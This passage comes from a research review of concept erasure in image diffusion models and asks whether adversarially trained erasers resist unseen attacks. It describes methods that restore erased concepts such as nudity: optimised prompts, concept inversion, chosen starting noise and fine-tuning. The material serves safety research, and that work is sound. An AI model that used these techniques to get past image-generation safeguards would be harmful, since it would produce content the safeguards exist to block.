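# Whether adversarially trained concept erasure in image generators holds against attacks it was not trained on

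## How a concept is erased from an image generator and where the result can be attacked

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces one chosen thing, such as nudity, a particular painter's style or a particular person's face. The chosen thing is the target concept, and the changed generator is the erased model. Developers turned to erasure because the alternatives have drawbacks. Anyone who has the code can switch off a filter placed around the generator. Removing the offending pictures from the training data and retraining takes a great deal of computation and works only in part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the computation for retraining Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours. It also compares the old and retrained versions on 4,703 prompts known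 to draw out inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the old version and 417 from the retrained one.

Erasure edits the weights of the finished model, which takes far less computation than retraining it. Early erasers were easy to bypass with strange-looking prompts, so some researchers developed robust erasers. During training, a robust eraser uses its own attack (the inner attack) to find ways to bring the concept back, and trains the model to withstand them. Developers of these methods report low success rates for attackers. The value of those rates depends on whether the protection also works against an unseen attack, one that differs in kind from the inner attack in what it varies or how it searches.

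### How the generator makes a picture

Research on erasure has centred on latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion follows. An image encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and an image decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The denoiser, a neural network that operates between the two, takes a noisy latent and predicts the noise in it. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors called the embedding. The denoiser takes in the embedding through cross-attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each vector at each location in the image. The text route is the path from the prompt through the text encoder into the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser has about 860 million parameters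 and the text encoder about 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

In training, the developer takes a captioned picture, encodes it, adds random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by a time step $t$, and has the denoiser guess that noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

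Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $z_t$ for the noisy latent and $c$ for the embedded caption. The average runs over pictures, captions, noise draws and time steps.

Generation runs the other way. It begins from a latent of pure noise, the starting noise $z_T$. The denoiser predicts the noise, the sampler takes some of it away, and after a few dozen rounds the decoder turns the clean latent into a picture. Left like this, the model follows prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed that by running the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerating the difference:

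$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image. The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of that shift, and 7.5 is a common default.

Many samplers also inject fresh randomness at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, described a family of samplers in which the amount of fresh noise is adjustable, and gave the name DDIM to the member that adds none. Its step is

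$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\tilde\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a fixed schedule that runs from 1 for a clean latent to nearly 0 for pure noise. The fraction is the model's current estimate of the clean latent, and the last term puts back slightly less noise than there was before. Since nothing in the step is random, the same starting noise with the same prompt always gives the same picture. Song and colleagues also found that one starting noise gives pictures with similar high-level features even when the number of steps changes. So the starting noise already carries part of the content, and an attacker who can choose it has something worth choosing.

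### What erasure changes

The eraser that later work most often attacks, and often builds on, is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota and colleagues. It needs no pictures, only the name of the target concept. The method keeps one frozen copy of the original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tunes another copy, with weights $\theta$, until its prediction for the name $c$ matches a target that the frozen copy supplies:

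$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

The right-hand side is the guidance formula with the sign flipped. It starts from the original model's prediction without a prompt and steps away from the concept by an amount that $\eta$ controls. ESD therefore trains the model to respond to the concept's name with pictures that look even less like the concept than those the original model would make unprompted.

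Gandikota and colleagues derived the formula from the distribution they wanted the model to have over images $x$. This distribution is proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x) / P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^\eta$, which is the original distribution with lower probability for images that the original model would label as $c$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns the denominator into the difference between the prediction with the name and the prediction without it.

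Guidance then strengthens the push. When a user types the erased name, the sampler applies the scale $s$ to the erased model's predictions. If fine-tuning has left the unprompted prediction roughly unchanged, substituting one formula into the other gives a step away from the concept that is $s\eta$ times the size of the original pull. With $s = 7.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the step is 7.5 times as large. This partly explains why a concept can look thoroughly erased when a user simply asks for it by name.

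The objective constrains the model's prediction for only one text condition, on latents generated by prompting the half-erased model with that same text. It has no term for other token strings, vectors that correspond to no word, or latents from other sources. The change may well extend to those cases, but only experiments can show how far.

The choice of layers affects how far the erasure spreads. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and its developers recommend it for erasing a named artist's style. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, which fine-tunes the other layers, because nudity has to be removed even when the prompt does not mention it. They also claimed that a user could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, so the erased model would be safe to distribute.

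### Four places to attack

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write Stable Diffusion as a function of the prompt. For thinking about attacks it helps to write out the other inputs too:

$$x = G(e,\; x_{\text{in}},\; z_T;\; \theta)$$

Here $e$ is the prompt or its embedding, $x_{\text{in}}$ an optional input image, $z_T$ the starting noise and $\theta$ the weights. With a deterministic sampler and fixed settings, these four determine the picture. An erasure method such as ESD changes $\theta$. Whoever runs the model still controls the other three, and someone who has downloaded the weights can also change $\theta$.

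A prompt attack searches for words or tokens that make the erased model produce the target concept, and anyone who can type a prompt can use the result. Concept inversion acts at a later step in text processing, by learning a continuous word embedding from example images. This embedding may not match any word in the vocabulary, so the attacker must be able to feed it to the model directly, which usually requires running a copy of the model.

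Image-to-image models take a picture together with the prompt, as *AdvI2I* (2024) describes. They commonly encode the picture, add a moderate amount of noise and start denoising from there, so the starting latent already has content. An image-conditioned attack optimises the input picture. Anyone who can upload a picture to the model can submit the optimised one, but producing it generally requires much more than upload access.

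In a starting-noise attack, the attacker chooses $z_T$ instead of drawing it at random. Anyone running the model locally can do this. If a website exposes only the random seed, users can try different random draws but can't set $z_T$ directly.

Finally, fine-tuning changes $\theta$ itself by training the erased model further. The attacker needs the weights and the means to train them, which is more than any other attack requires.

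Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Finding an attack and using it may require different access, a distinction these labels blur. For example, a prompt found with full access to one model is still ordinary text, so anyone can try it on another service.

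White-box attacks are the appropriate test of the claim that an erased model's weights are safe to share. Kim and Qi remark that attackers rarely have access to the denoiser in the real world. That is fair for a hosted service, but it describes Stable Diffusion poorly, because its weights are public, and it applies even less to an erased model released on the understanding that sharing its weights is safe.

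### The standard prompt attacks

Five prompt attacks come up again and again in tests of erased models. The best known of the white-box ones share an objective, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

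with a limit on how far the new prompt $c'$ may stray from the original $c$. The attacker looks for a prompt under which the erased model predicts the same noise that the original model predicts for the forbidden prompt. If the predictions agree at every step, the pictures will agree too. Set beside the ESD objective, this is nearly its mirror image: ESD holds the prompt fixed and adjusts the weights until the prediction moves away, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the prompt until it comes back. Alternating the two is the basic idea of adversarial training.

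*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced P4D, the clearest case. The attacker uses the original model to generate a forbidden image, adds noise to it, and searches for tokens that make the erased model's noise prediction match the original's. This requires white-box access to the erased model and a working copy of the original.

UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), does not need the second model. It uses the observation that a diffusion model is also a classifier, because it removes noise from a picture more accurately when it has a caption that fits. The attacker takes any picture of the concept, which can come from the internet, and searches for the prompt that gives the erased model the lowest denoising error on that picture. The search minimizes the ordinary training loss by changing the prompt while the model's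 weights stay frozen. On the same GPU, it took about 26 minutes per prompt, compared with about 35 for P4D.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes a black-box attack that searches for prompts using only a text encoder, not the target model. The attack takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and averages the differences into a single direction that represents the concept. It adds this direction to the embedding of another prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidates, to find tokens whose embedding is close to the result.

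The attack in *MMA-Diffusion* (2023) also relies on a stand-in text encoder, optimising a string of tokens until its features align with those of explicit content. A second part of the attack adds small perturbations to an input image. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) presents a fully black-box search that starts from a prompt that a safety filter has blocked, queries the generator repeatedly, and uses reinforcement learning to decide which tokens to change based on the results. Both attacks were designed mainly to get past filters around a model, so testing an erased model with either one uses it for a somewhat different purpose.

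Many of the prompts that these searches produce are close to gibberish. *AdvI2I* reports that even a simple filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, cut the success of such prompts by around 58% on average. A hosted service can run such a filter, but a person with the weights on their own machine has no reason to.

### What an attack success rate counts

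The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts after which a classifier finds the target concept in the image. For $N$ attempts with resulting images $x_i$ and a classifier $f$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = c]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. (Kim and Qi call the same fraction the Erasure Success Rate, which invites confusion, since a low value is the good outcome for the eraser.)

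The formula is simple, but its result depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. In an invented example, an attacker tries ten prompts on an erased model and gets one picture from each. A nudity detector scores the pictures 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Rule for counting | Hits | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.45 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Score above 0.6 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
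| Score above 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Above 0.45, but with a detector that ignores men's bare chests, which account for two of the hits | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Above 0.45, leaving out the first two prompts because they worked without any attack | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

Generating several pictures per prompt also changes the figure. If a prompt works on one picture in five and the draws are independent, three draws will produce at least one hit $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the time.

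Published tests differ in all these ways, though they share most of their materials. They usually attack Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and the erased concept is usually nudity, Van Gogh's style or an everyday object such as a church, a parachute or a garbage truck. Nudity prompts mostly come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the collection of 4,703 prompts that Gandikota's group used, and the usual detector is NudeNet. Chin and colleagues set its threshold at 0.45, draw three pictures per prompt and count the prompt as a success if NudeNet flags any of them. Hsu and colleagues draw one picture and count it only if NudeNet reports one of four labels for exposed intimate parts. When they instead ran three configurations of Ring-A-Bell and counted a prompt if any of them worked, the attack's success rate against ESD rose from 36% to 56%.

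For artistic style, the reported attack success rate also depends on how strict the classifier is. In the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments, Zhang and colleagues reported a 32% success rate against ESD when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's first guess among 129 styles, and 76% when he only had to be in the top three. These rates include prompts that succeed without an attack. For UCE, an eraser that edits the cross-attention weights by a direct formula, the paper reports 94% success under attack on the first-guess measure, but 62% of the Van Gogh prompts already succeeded unmodified.

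The choice of test prompts can matter as much as any of these factors. Chin and colleagues began with 854 nudity prompts and, to test ESD, kept the 361 that ESD handled safely and the original model did not, so none of the prompts worked against ESD without the attack. Zhang and colleagues used 142 prompts, including ones that ESD already failed to handle safely without an attack. With nudity as the target concept, P4D's success rate against ESD was 51% in Chin and colleagues' paper, for the better of its two variants at default settings, and 70% in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

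## The case that adversarial training makes erasure robust

Developers of robust erasers see the success of prompt attacks on ESD as a reason to run such attacks during training. Researchers had already hardened image classifiers with this approach, called adversarial training, and that is the main reason for trying it on generators.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, write the aim as a game between two players, known as a min-max problem. In the notation used so far, it is

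$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{p}\; P_{z_T}\left[\,c \text{ appears in } G(p, z_T; \theta)\,\right]$$

The attacker picks the text input $p$ that makes the target concept $c$ most likely to appear, and the developer picks the weights $\theta$ that make $c$ unlikely even in this worst case. Here $p$ may be ordinary words or a vector that matches no word. But the attacker controls only the text input, and the starting noise is averaged over random draws. Even a perfect solution would therefore not guarantee robustness against someone who picks the noise, uploads a picture or fine-tunes the model.

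Nobody can check every text input to find the worst case, so robust erasers search for inputs that bring back the erased concept. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how these methods alternate between this search and updating the model's weights. If the search is weak, many successful inputs can remain undiscovered when training ends.

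### AdvUnlearn step by step

Zhang and colleagues built AdvUnlearn, the eraser in their 2024 paper on defensive unlearning, on a looser form of this game. In a strict min-max problem the two players fight over a single quantity. AdvUnlearn gives each player its own loss, which makes it a two-level problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

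The lower level uses P4D's loss to find the prompt $c^*$ that best restores the concept in the current model. The upper level then applies the ESD loss to $c^*$.

Each of the 1,000 training rounds starts with a random vector, which the program places in front of the concept's name as if it were an extra word. Thirty gradient steps adjust the vector to lower the attack loss. The program then holds the vector fixed and updates the model using the ESD loss for the prefixed name. The vector can match a real token or none at all, so the search is wider than one limited to real tokens.

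Zhang and colleagues first tried plain adversarial training, fine-tuning the denoiser as ESD does. With nudity as the target concept, the attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 73.24% for ESD to 43.48%, but image quality also fell. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated and real images are statistically more alike, rose from 18.18 for ESD to 26.48, compared with 16.70 for the original model.

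Their explanation is that the ESD loss only pushes the model away from the concept, and nothing in it holds the rest of the model's abilities in place. They therefore added a second term to the upper level:

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tilde c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde c$ is a harmless prompt from a retain set, and the term penalises the model when its output for that prompt differs from the original model's. The retain set holds 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, filtered by a language model to remove any that might lead to the target concept. Adding the term brought the FID back down to 19.88 but raised the ASR to 64.79%, which erased most of the gain in robustness.

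The last change was to train the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The text encoder has far fewer parameters, so training converges sooner. A developer can then move the trained encoder into another generator that uses the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found components in the text encoder with a causal influence on the image. The table gives their results for erasing nudity.

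| Method | Part trained | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with plain adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn, with the retain-set term | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, full method | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

ESD on the text encoder has the lowest ASR, but its FID of 59.10 shows that the model has lost much of its general ability. The full method is the first in the table to combine a large drop in ASR with an FID close to that of ESD. However, its pictures match their prompts less well. Its CLIP score, which measures this match using a model trained to pair pictures with captions, is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD.

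Adversarial training worked better for styles and objects than for nudity. Under the same attack, the ASR fell from 36% with ESD to 2% with adversarial training for Van Gogh's style, from 60% to 6% for churches, and from 58% to 14% for parachutes. Training just the first layer of the text encoder was enough for these concepts, whereas robustness for nudity kept improving as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers. The nudity-erased encoder also lowered the ASR in generators it was not trained with. The ASR fell from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to version 1.4, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, which is less similar.

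The headline ASR of 21.13% reflects a chosen balance between robustness and CLIP score. Lowering the weight $\gamma$ of the retain-set term from 0.3 to 0.1 gives an ASR of 13.18% and a CLIP score of 0.282, while raising it to 0.7 gives 36.63% and 0.300. The ASR is 51.41% when the retain set is built from a different list of objects without filtering by the language model, and 36.63% when the learned vector replaces the concept's name instead of preceding it. These results don't count against the method, but a developer who uses the same loss but changes these details should not expect the published figure.

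Zhang and colleagues also tested the nudity-erased model against several other attacks. P4D succeeded on 19.72% of prompts, PEZ on 3.52%, and PH2P, a method related to PEZ, on 5.63%. Kim and Qi describe PEZ as recovering a text prompt from a picture by CLIP similarity, without access to the diffusion model. Concept inversion had the highest success rate of these attacks, 39.44%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its larger search space.

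### Other ways to run the inner attack

RACE uses a much cheaper search. Earlier attacks optimised a prompt over many time steps of the diffusion process, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times in training. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found that one time step is enough to recover nudity from ESD. Their inner attack adds a small shift $\delta$ to the concept's text embedding and solves

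$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le r}\; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c+\delta, t)\rVert_2^2$$

where the constraint stops any coordinate from moving by more than $r$. Training then applies the ESD target to the shifted embedding, so that a whole box around the concept leads to the harmless prediction. RACE fine-tunes the denoiser in the layers that ESD would use. Its developers tested it on unmodified I2P prompts, PEZ, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the ASR fell from 80% to 47% for nudity and from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh. It barely moved for illegal activity, from 85% to 80%, a concept that covers many unlike scenes and may not fit in a small box around one phrase. For nudity, the FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16.

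*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these erasers, leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small trainable module after each cross-attention layer. The modules amount to 0.37% of the denoiser's parameters. A regularising term limits their effect to parts of the image where the original model's attention to the concept's name is high. The inner attack learns a few extra vectors appended to the concept's embedding, using the same kind of loss as AdvUnlearn. Huang and colleagues tested Receler on I2P prompts, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and ordinary paraphrases written by ChatGPT. With nudity erased, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 1.1% of the time on Receler and 55.8% on ESD, while P4D succeeded 31.2% of the time on Receler and 54.3% on ESD. Violence was harder to erase, and Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 59.2% of the time.

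RECE needs no gradient search at all. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from UCE, the eraser that edits cross-attention weights by a direct formula. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding by two matrices, called the key and value projections. The inner attack looks for an embedding $c'$ that gives the same products in the edited model as the concept's own embedding $c$ gave in the original:

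$$\min_{c'}\; \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with one exact solution. The last term keeps $c'$ small, because erasing a large vector damages unrelated concepts. RECE then erases $c'$ with the UCE formula and repeats the process. It changes only the key and value matrices, which make up 2.23% of the denoiser, and takes about three seconds.

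Gong and colleagues tested RECE against UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. After three rounds the derived embedding no longer produced nude pictures, so the erasure was complete as measured by RECE's own inner attack. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 65.49% of prompts and P4D on 64.79%, compared with about 80% each for UCE. Concept Ablation, an eraser with no inner attack, did equally well against UnlearnDiffAtk and slightly better against P4D. RECE had a clear advantage only against Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded on 13.38% of prompts, compared with 33.10% for UCE. Fully defeating the inner attack is therefore of limited use if it poorly approximates the attacks the model later faces.

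STEREO has the widest search of the early methods because its inner attack is concept inversion. Srivatsan and colleagues argue that earlier robust erasers left "blind spots" in the embedding space. Erasing synonyms along with the name did not stop concept inversion from bringing back churches. STEREO's first stage erases the concept from the denoiser, learns a new word embedding from images generated by the original model, adds that embedding to the list of things to erase, and repeats. This produces a highly robust but badly degraded model, so the second stage discards it, returns to the original weights, and erases the concept once. It steers the denoiser away from every embedding on the list while anchor concepts keep the rest of the model near its starting point. Srivatsan and colleagues reported greater robustness than seven other erasers against prompt attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk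 and Ring-A-Bell, and against concept inversion, which STEREO trained on but most robust erasers did not.

Two later methods try to achieve robustness with fewer drawbacks. Yin and colleagues observe that AdvUnlearn and RACE save time by estimating the attack loss from very few noise samples, and that the resulting embeddings capture the concept less well than those from a thorough search. Their eraser, S-GRACE, uses a single sample and adds a term that keeps the learned embedding close in meaning to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder. It trains the text encoder and takes four minutes. They tested it against P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the ASR was 12.68% for nudity but 73.47% for illegal activity. *AEGIS* (Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no retained data. When an update meant to preserve other abilities would undo some of the erasure, the method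 removes the conflicting part of that update. Li and colleagues report markedly lower attack success, with image quality as good as or better than that of earlier methods.

### What each eraser trained against

The inner attacks of all six robust erasers in the table search for text inputs, so none trains against optimised input images, chosen starting noise or fine-tuning of the weights. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) similarly describes AdvUnlearn's training as still confined to the text space. The table's last column lists attacks that also use text but differ in kind from the inner attack.

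| Eraser | Inner attack | Parts trained | Text attacks never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Learned vector in front of the concept's name, with P4D's loss | Text encoder | Ring-A-Bell; word embeddings learned from sets of example images |
| RACE | Bounded shift of the concept's text embedding, at one time step | Denoiser | Token searches; learned word embeddings, which have no such bound |
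| Receler | Learned vectors after the concept's embedding, with a loss like P4D's | Small modules added after the cross-attention layers | Token searches; word embeddings learned from example images |
| RECE | Exact least-squares solution for an embedding that restores the old keys and values | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Every attack that searches through the whole denoiser; Ring-A-Bell |
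| STEREO | Word embeddings learned from example images over several rounds | Denoiser | Token searches, including Ring-A-Bell |
| S-GRACE | Learned word embedding held close to the concept's meaning | Text encoder | Ring-A-Bell; word embeddings learned from sets of example images |

Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk unseen for AdvUnlearn because its loss differs from the one used in training. The difference is small, since both the attack and the training use gradients to search for something to put in front of the prompt. Their own results suggest that the two losses are nearly interchangeable. They ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on six nudity-erased models, five of which had no adversarial training, and the two attacks' success rates never differed by more than five percentage points. The similar success rates against AdvUnlearn, 19.72% and 21.13%, are therefore to be expected whether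 or not its protection carries over to other kinds of attack.

### Why protection might carry over

Adversarial training can cover only a few kinds of attack, so the case for it depends on reasons to expect protection against the rest. One reason is that text attacks may all target the same set of embeddings. However an attacker finds a prompt, the denoiser receives only the resulting embedding, which has to make it predict the concept. Yin and colleagues describe a "target concept space" that a good inner attack should capture. If there is one such region and training makes all of it harmless, erasure would hold against text attacks regardless of how they find their prompts.

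The best evidence for this comes from Receler. Huang and colleagues trained the modules with and without the inner attack, then tested them on paraphrases, such as a description of a jet when the erased concept was an aeroplane. An object detector found the erased object in 26.3% of the pictures without the inner attack and 17.6% with it. The inner attack had used learned vectors and the test used plain English, so some of the protection carried over. The test was mild, though, because nobody had optimised the paraphrases against the model. The RECE results are harder to reconcile with a single region, since the inner attack stopped finding anything while two prompt attacks still succeeded about 65% of the time.

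To settle this, researchers would have to run several unrelated attacks on the same model, erased without adversarial training, and compare where the successful embeddings lie. They would then train the model against one attack and run the others on the result, searching for new prompts rather than replaying old ones, because an attacker can always search again.

Another defence of the approach is to claim robustness only against prompt attacks. Kim and colleagues concentrate on these because services such as Midjourney rely mainly on text prompts. The argument is good where users can enter only text, because stopping prompt attacks is then enough. A developer who relies on it needs to show that the service accepts no other input, including image uploads. It would also help to know how much misuse happens on hosted services and how much on private machines.

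The usual reason for preferring erasure to a filter is that a person with access to the model can delete the filter. But that person can also feed any embedding to the model, so robustness to prompts alone is not enough. With AdvUnlearn, they could simply restore the original text encoder, because it is a public download and the denoiser is unchanged. Receler's added modules are just as easy to remove. The prompt-only argument can therefore support robust erasure on a hosted service, but not the claim that an erased model is safe to give away.

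The most flexible argument is that if a new attack works, the developer can add it to the inner attack and train again. A better inner search does make erasure more robust. When Yin and colleagues removed the term that keeps S-GRACE's learned embedding close to the concept, the attack success rate (ASR) under UnlearnDiffAtk rose from 12.68% to 73.94%. When Zhang and colleagues cut AdvUnlearn's inner search from thirty steps to one, the ASR rose from 21.13% to 28.87%, although each training round took 12 seconds instead of 79. Widening the search to a new kind of attack has worked at least once. *SuMa* (2025), which presents another eraser, reports that RACE remains vulnerable to concept inversion and that STEREO resists it but reduces image quality.

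Each addition to the inner attack gives the model more inputs to unlearn, which can reduce image quality. In a small example from RACE, also erasing three near-synonyms of "nudity" lowered the ASR under P4D from 49% to 42% but raised the FID (higher is worse) from 25.16 to 30.97. It is also unclear whether a wider inner attack protects against anything beyond what the developer added. S-GRACE has some of the lowest rates yet reported under prompt attacks, but Yin and colleagues say it remains vulnerable to concept inversion. If that is typical, models will remain vulnerable to whatever attacks their developers have not yet added. A fair test would hold out one kind of attack throughout development, widen the inner attack with all the others, and measure whether the held-out attack succeeds less often than before.

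## The case that erasure blocks the prompt and leaves the knowledge

Critics doubt that developers can make erasure hold by adding more attacks to the inner search. They think most erasers change how a model responds to text but leave much residual knowledge in its weights, meaning the remaining ability to produce the target concept. If so, an attacker who needs no text can get around even very thorough training against prompts.

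### Erasure as an input filter

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that seven early erasers, including ESD and UCE, work as a kind of input filter. The filter would sit inside the model, unlike an ordinary one that checks the prompt beforehand. The model could still draw the concept but would no longer do so for certain inputs.

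They put the point in terms of probability. For an image $x$ that shows the concept and a text input $y$, the overall chance of producing $x$ is

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y P_\theta(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Pham and colleagues believe that erasers lower $P_\theta(x \mid y)$ only for some inputs, such as the concept's name, and leave the other terms of the sum alone. Lowering the whole sum would be more thorough, but nobody can compute it for a model of this size. They suggest adversarial training as a possible substitute, and the developers of robust erasers chose it too. Even a very small sum would not rule out an attack, because the sum weights each input by how often it occurs. A strange vector that no ordinary user would enter adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it brings the concept back every time.

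Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) base their case on concept inversion, which got around all seven erasers. They learned word embeddings on models with Van Gogh's style erased, and those embeddings also produced the style in the original Stable Diffusion. If erasure had scrambled everything the model associates with Van Gogh, an embedding fitted to the erased model would have no particular reason to work in the original. Because the embeddings work in both, the two models probably share some routes to the style that erasure left open. The preprint concluded that erasers were "merely remapping the concept in token space", while the final version says only that "some degree of input filtering is occurring". The second wording fits the evidence better, since a surviving route does not show how much else the model lost.

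Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, state the same idea formally. A typical eraser aims to reduce the concept's probability to zero for every prompt in a chosen set, which leaves other prompts and slightly different weights unconstrained. They propose that a concept is not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, gives it any probability above zero. That standard is too strict to be useful without a higher threshold. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step gives almost any image some tiny probability, so even a model that had never seen the concept would probably fail the test.

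### What training over prompts leaves open

The critics' argument also applies to robust erasers, because their min-max training searches for the worst text input but only averages over the starting noise. Suppose training goes so well that even the most effective attack prompt brings the concept back for only one starting noise in 1,000. The developer would measure an attack success rate of about 0.1%. But an attacker who can choose the noise needs to find only one that works. Trying random seeds would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and a search guided by gradients might take far fewer. AdvUnlearn has the same gap, because Zhang and colleagues search for the worst prompt but only average over noisy latents.

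The objective does not include input images, but an attacker can choose one that gives a latent that generation from pure noise would almost never reach. Although the weights are part of the objective, the inner search holds them fixed, so training never tests what slightly different weights would produce. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) likewise observes that existing methods largely neglect whether erasure lasts through later fine-tuning.

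An objective that covered all of these attacks would look like this, with $\delta$ standing for a change to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p,\,x_{\text{in}},\,z_T,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{1}\left[\,c \text{ appears in } G(p, x_{\text{in}}, z_T;\, \theta+\delta)\,\right]$$

No developer could defend a model against an attacker without limits, who could upload a picture that already shows the concept or fine-tune the model until it learned the concept from scratch. A fair test has to limit what the input picture may show, how unusual the noise may be and how much the weights may change.

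Training on prompts may still give some protection against these attacks. Every picture passes through the same denoiser, so an update that stops it from responding to many embeddings could also change what it does with an empty prompt. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE cannot give this protection because they leave the denoiser unchanged. Given the same embedding and starting noise, it produces the same picture as before, so the critics are right that the knowledge is still in it. RACE, RECE and STEREO do change the denoiser, and only experiments can show whether they remove the knowledge from it.

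### Avoidance and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which an eraser could stop a model from drawing a concept. (Gandikota, who led the work on ESD, is one of the co-authors.) Bayes' rule shows how they differ:

$$P_\theta(x \mid c) \propto P_\theta(x)\;P_\theta(c \mid x)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt. Guidance strengthens the second factor, which is how strongly the model connects that image with the text $c$. In what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, the eraser disturbs the second factor, so the concept's name no longer steers the model towards the concept. In destruction-based removal, the eraser lowers the first factor, so the model is unlikely to draw the concept whatever the prompt.

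Typing the concept's name gives a harmless picture whether the eraser works by avoidance or by removal, so the usual test cannot distinguish the two. An attack that uses no text should distinguish them, because it depends only on the first factor. If the eraser works by avoidance, such an attack should succeed about as often as on the original model. If it works by removal, the attack should mostly fail, and the output should drift towards something similar that is still likely under the model.

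ESD was meant to remove the target concept, but its training loss applies only to the concept's name, and Lu and colleagues classify it as an avoidance method.

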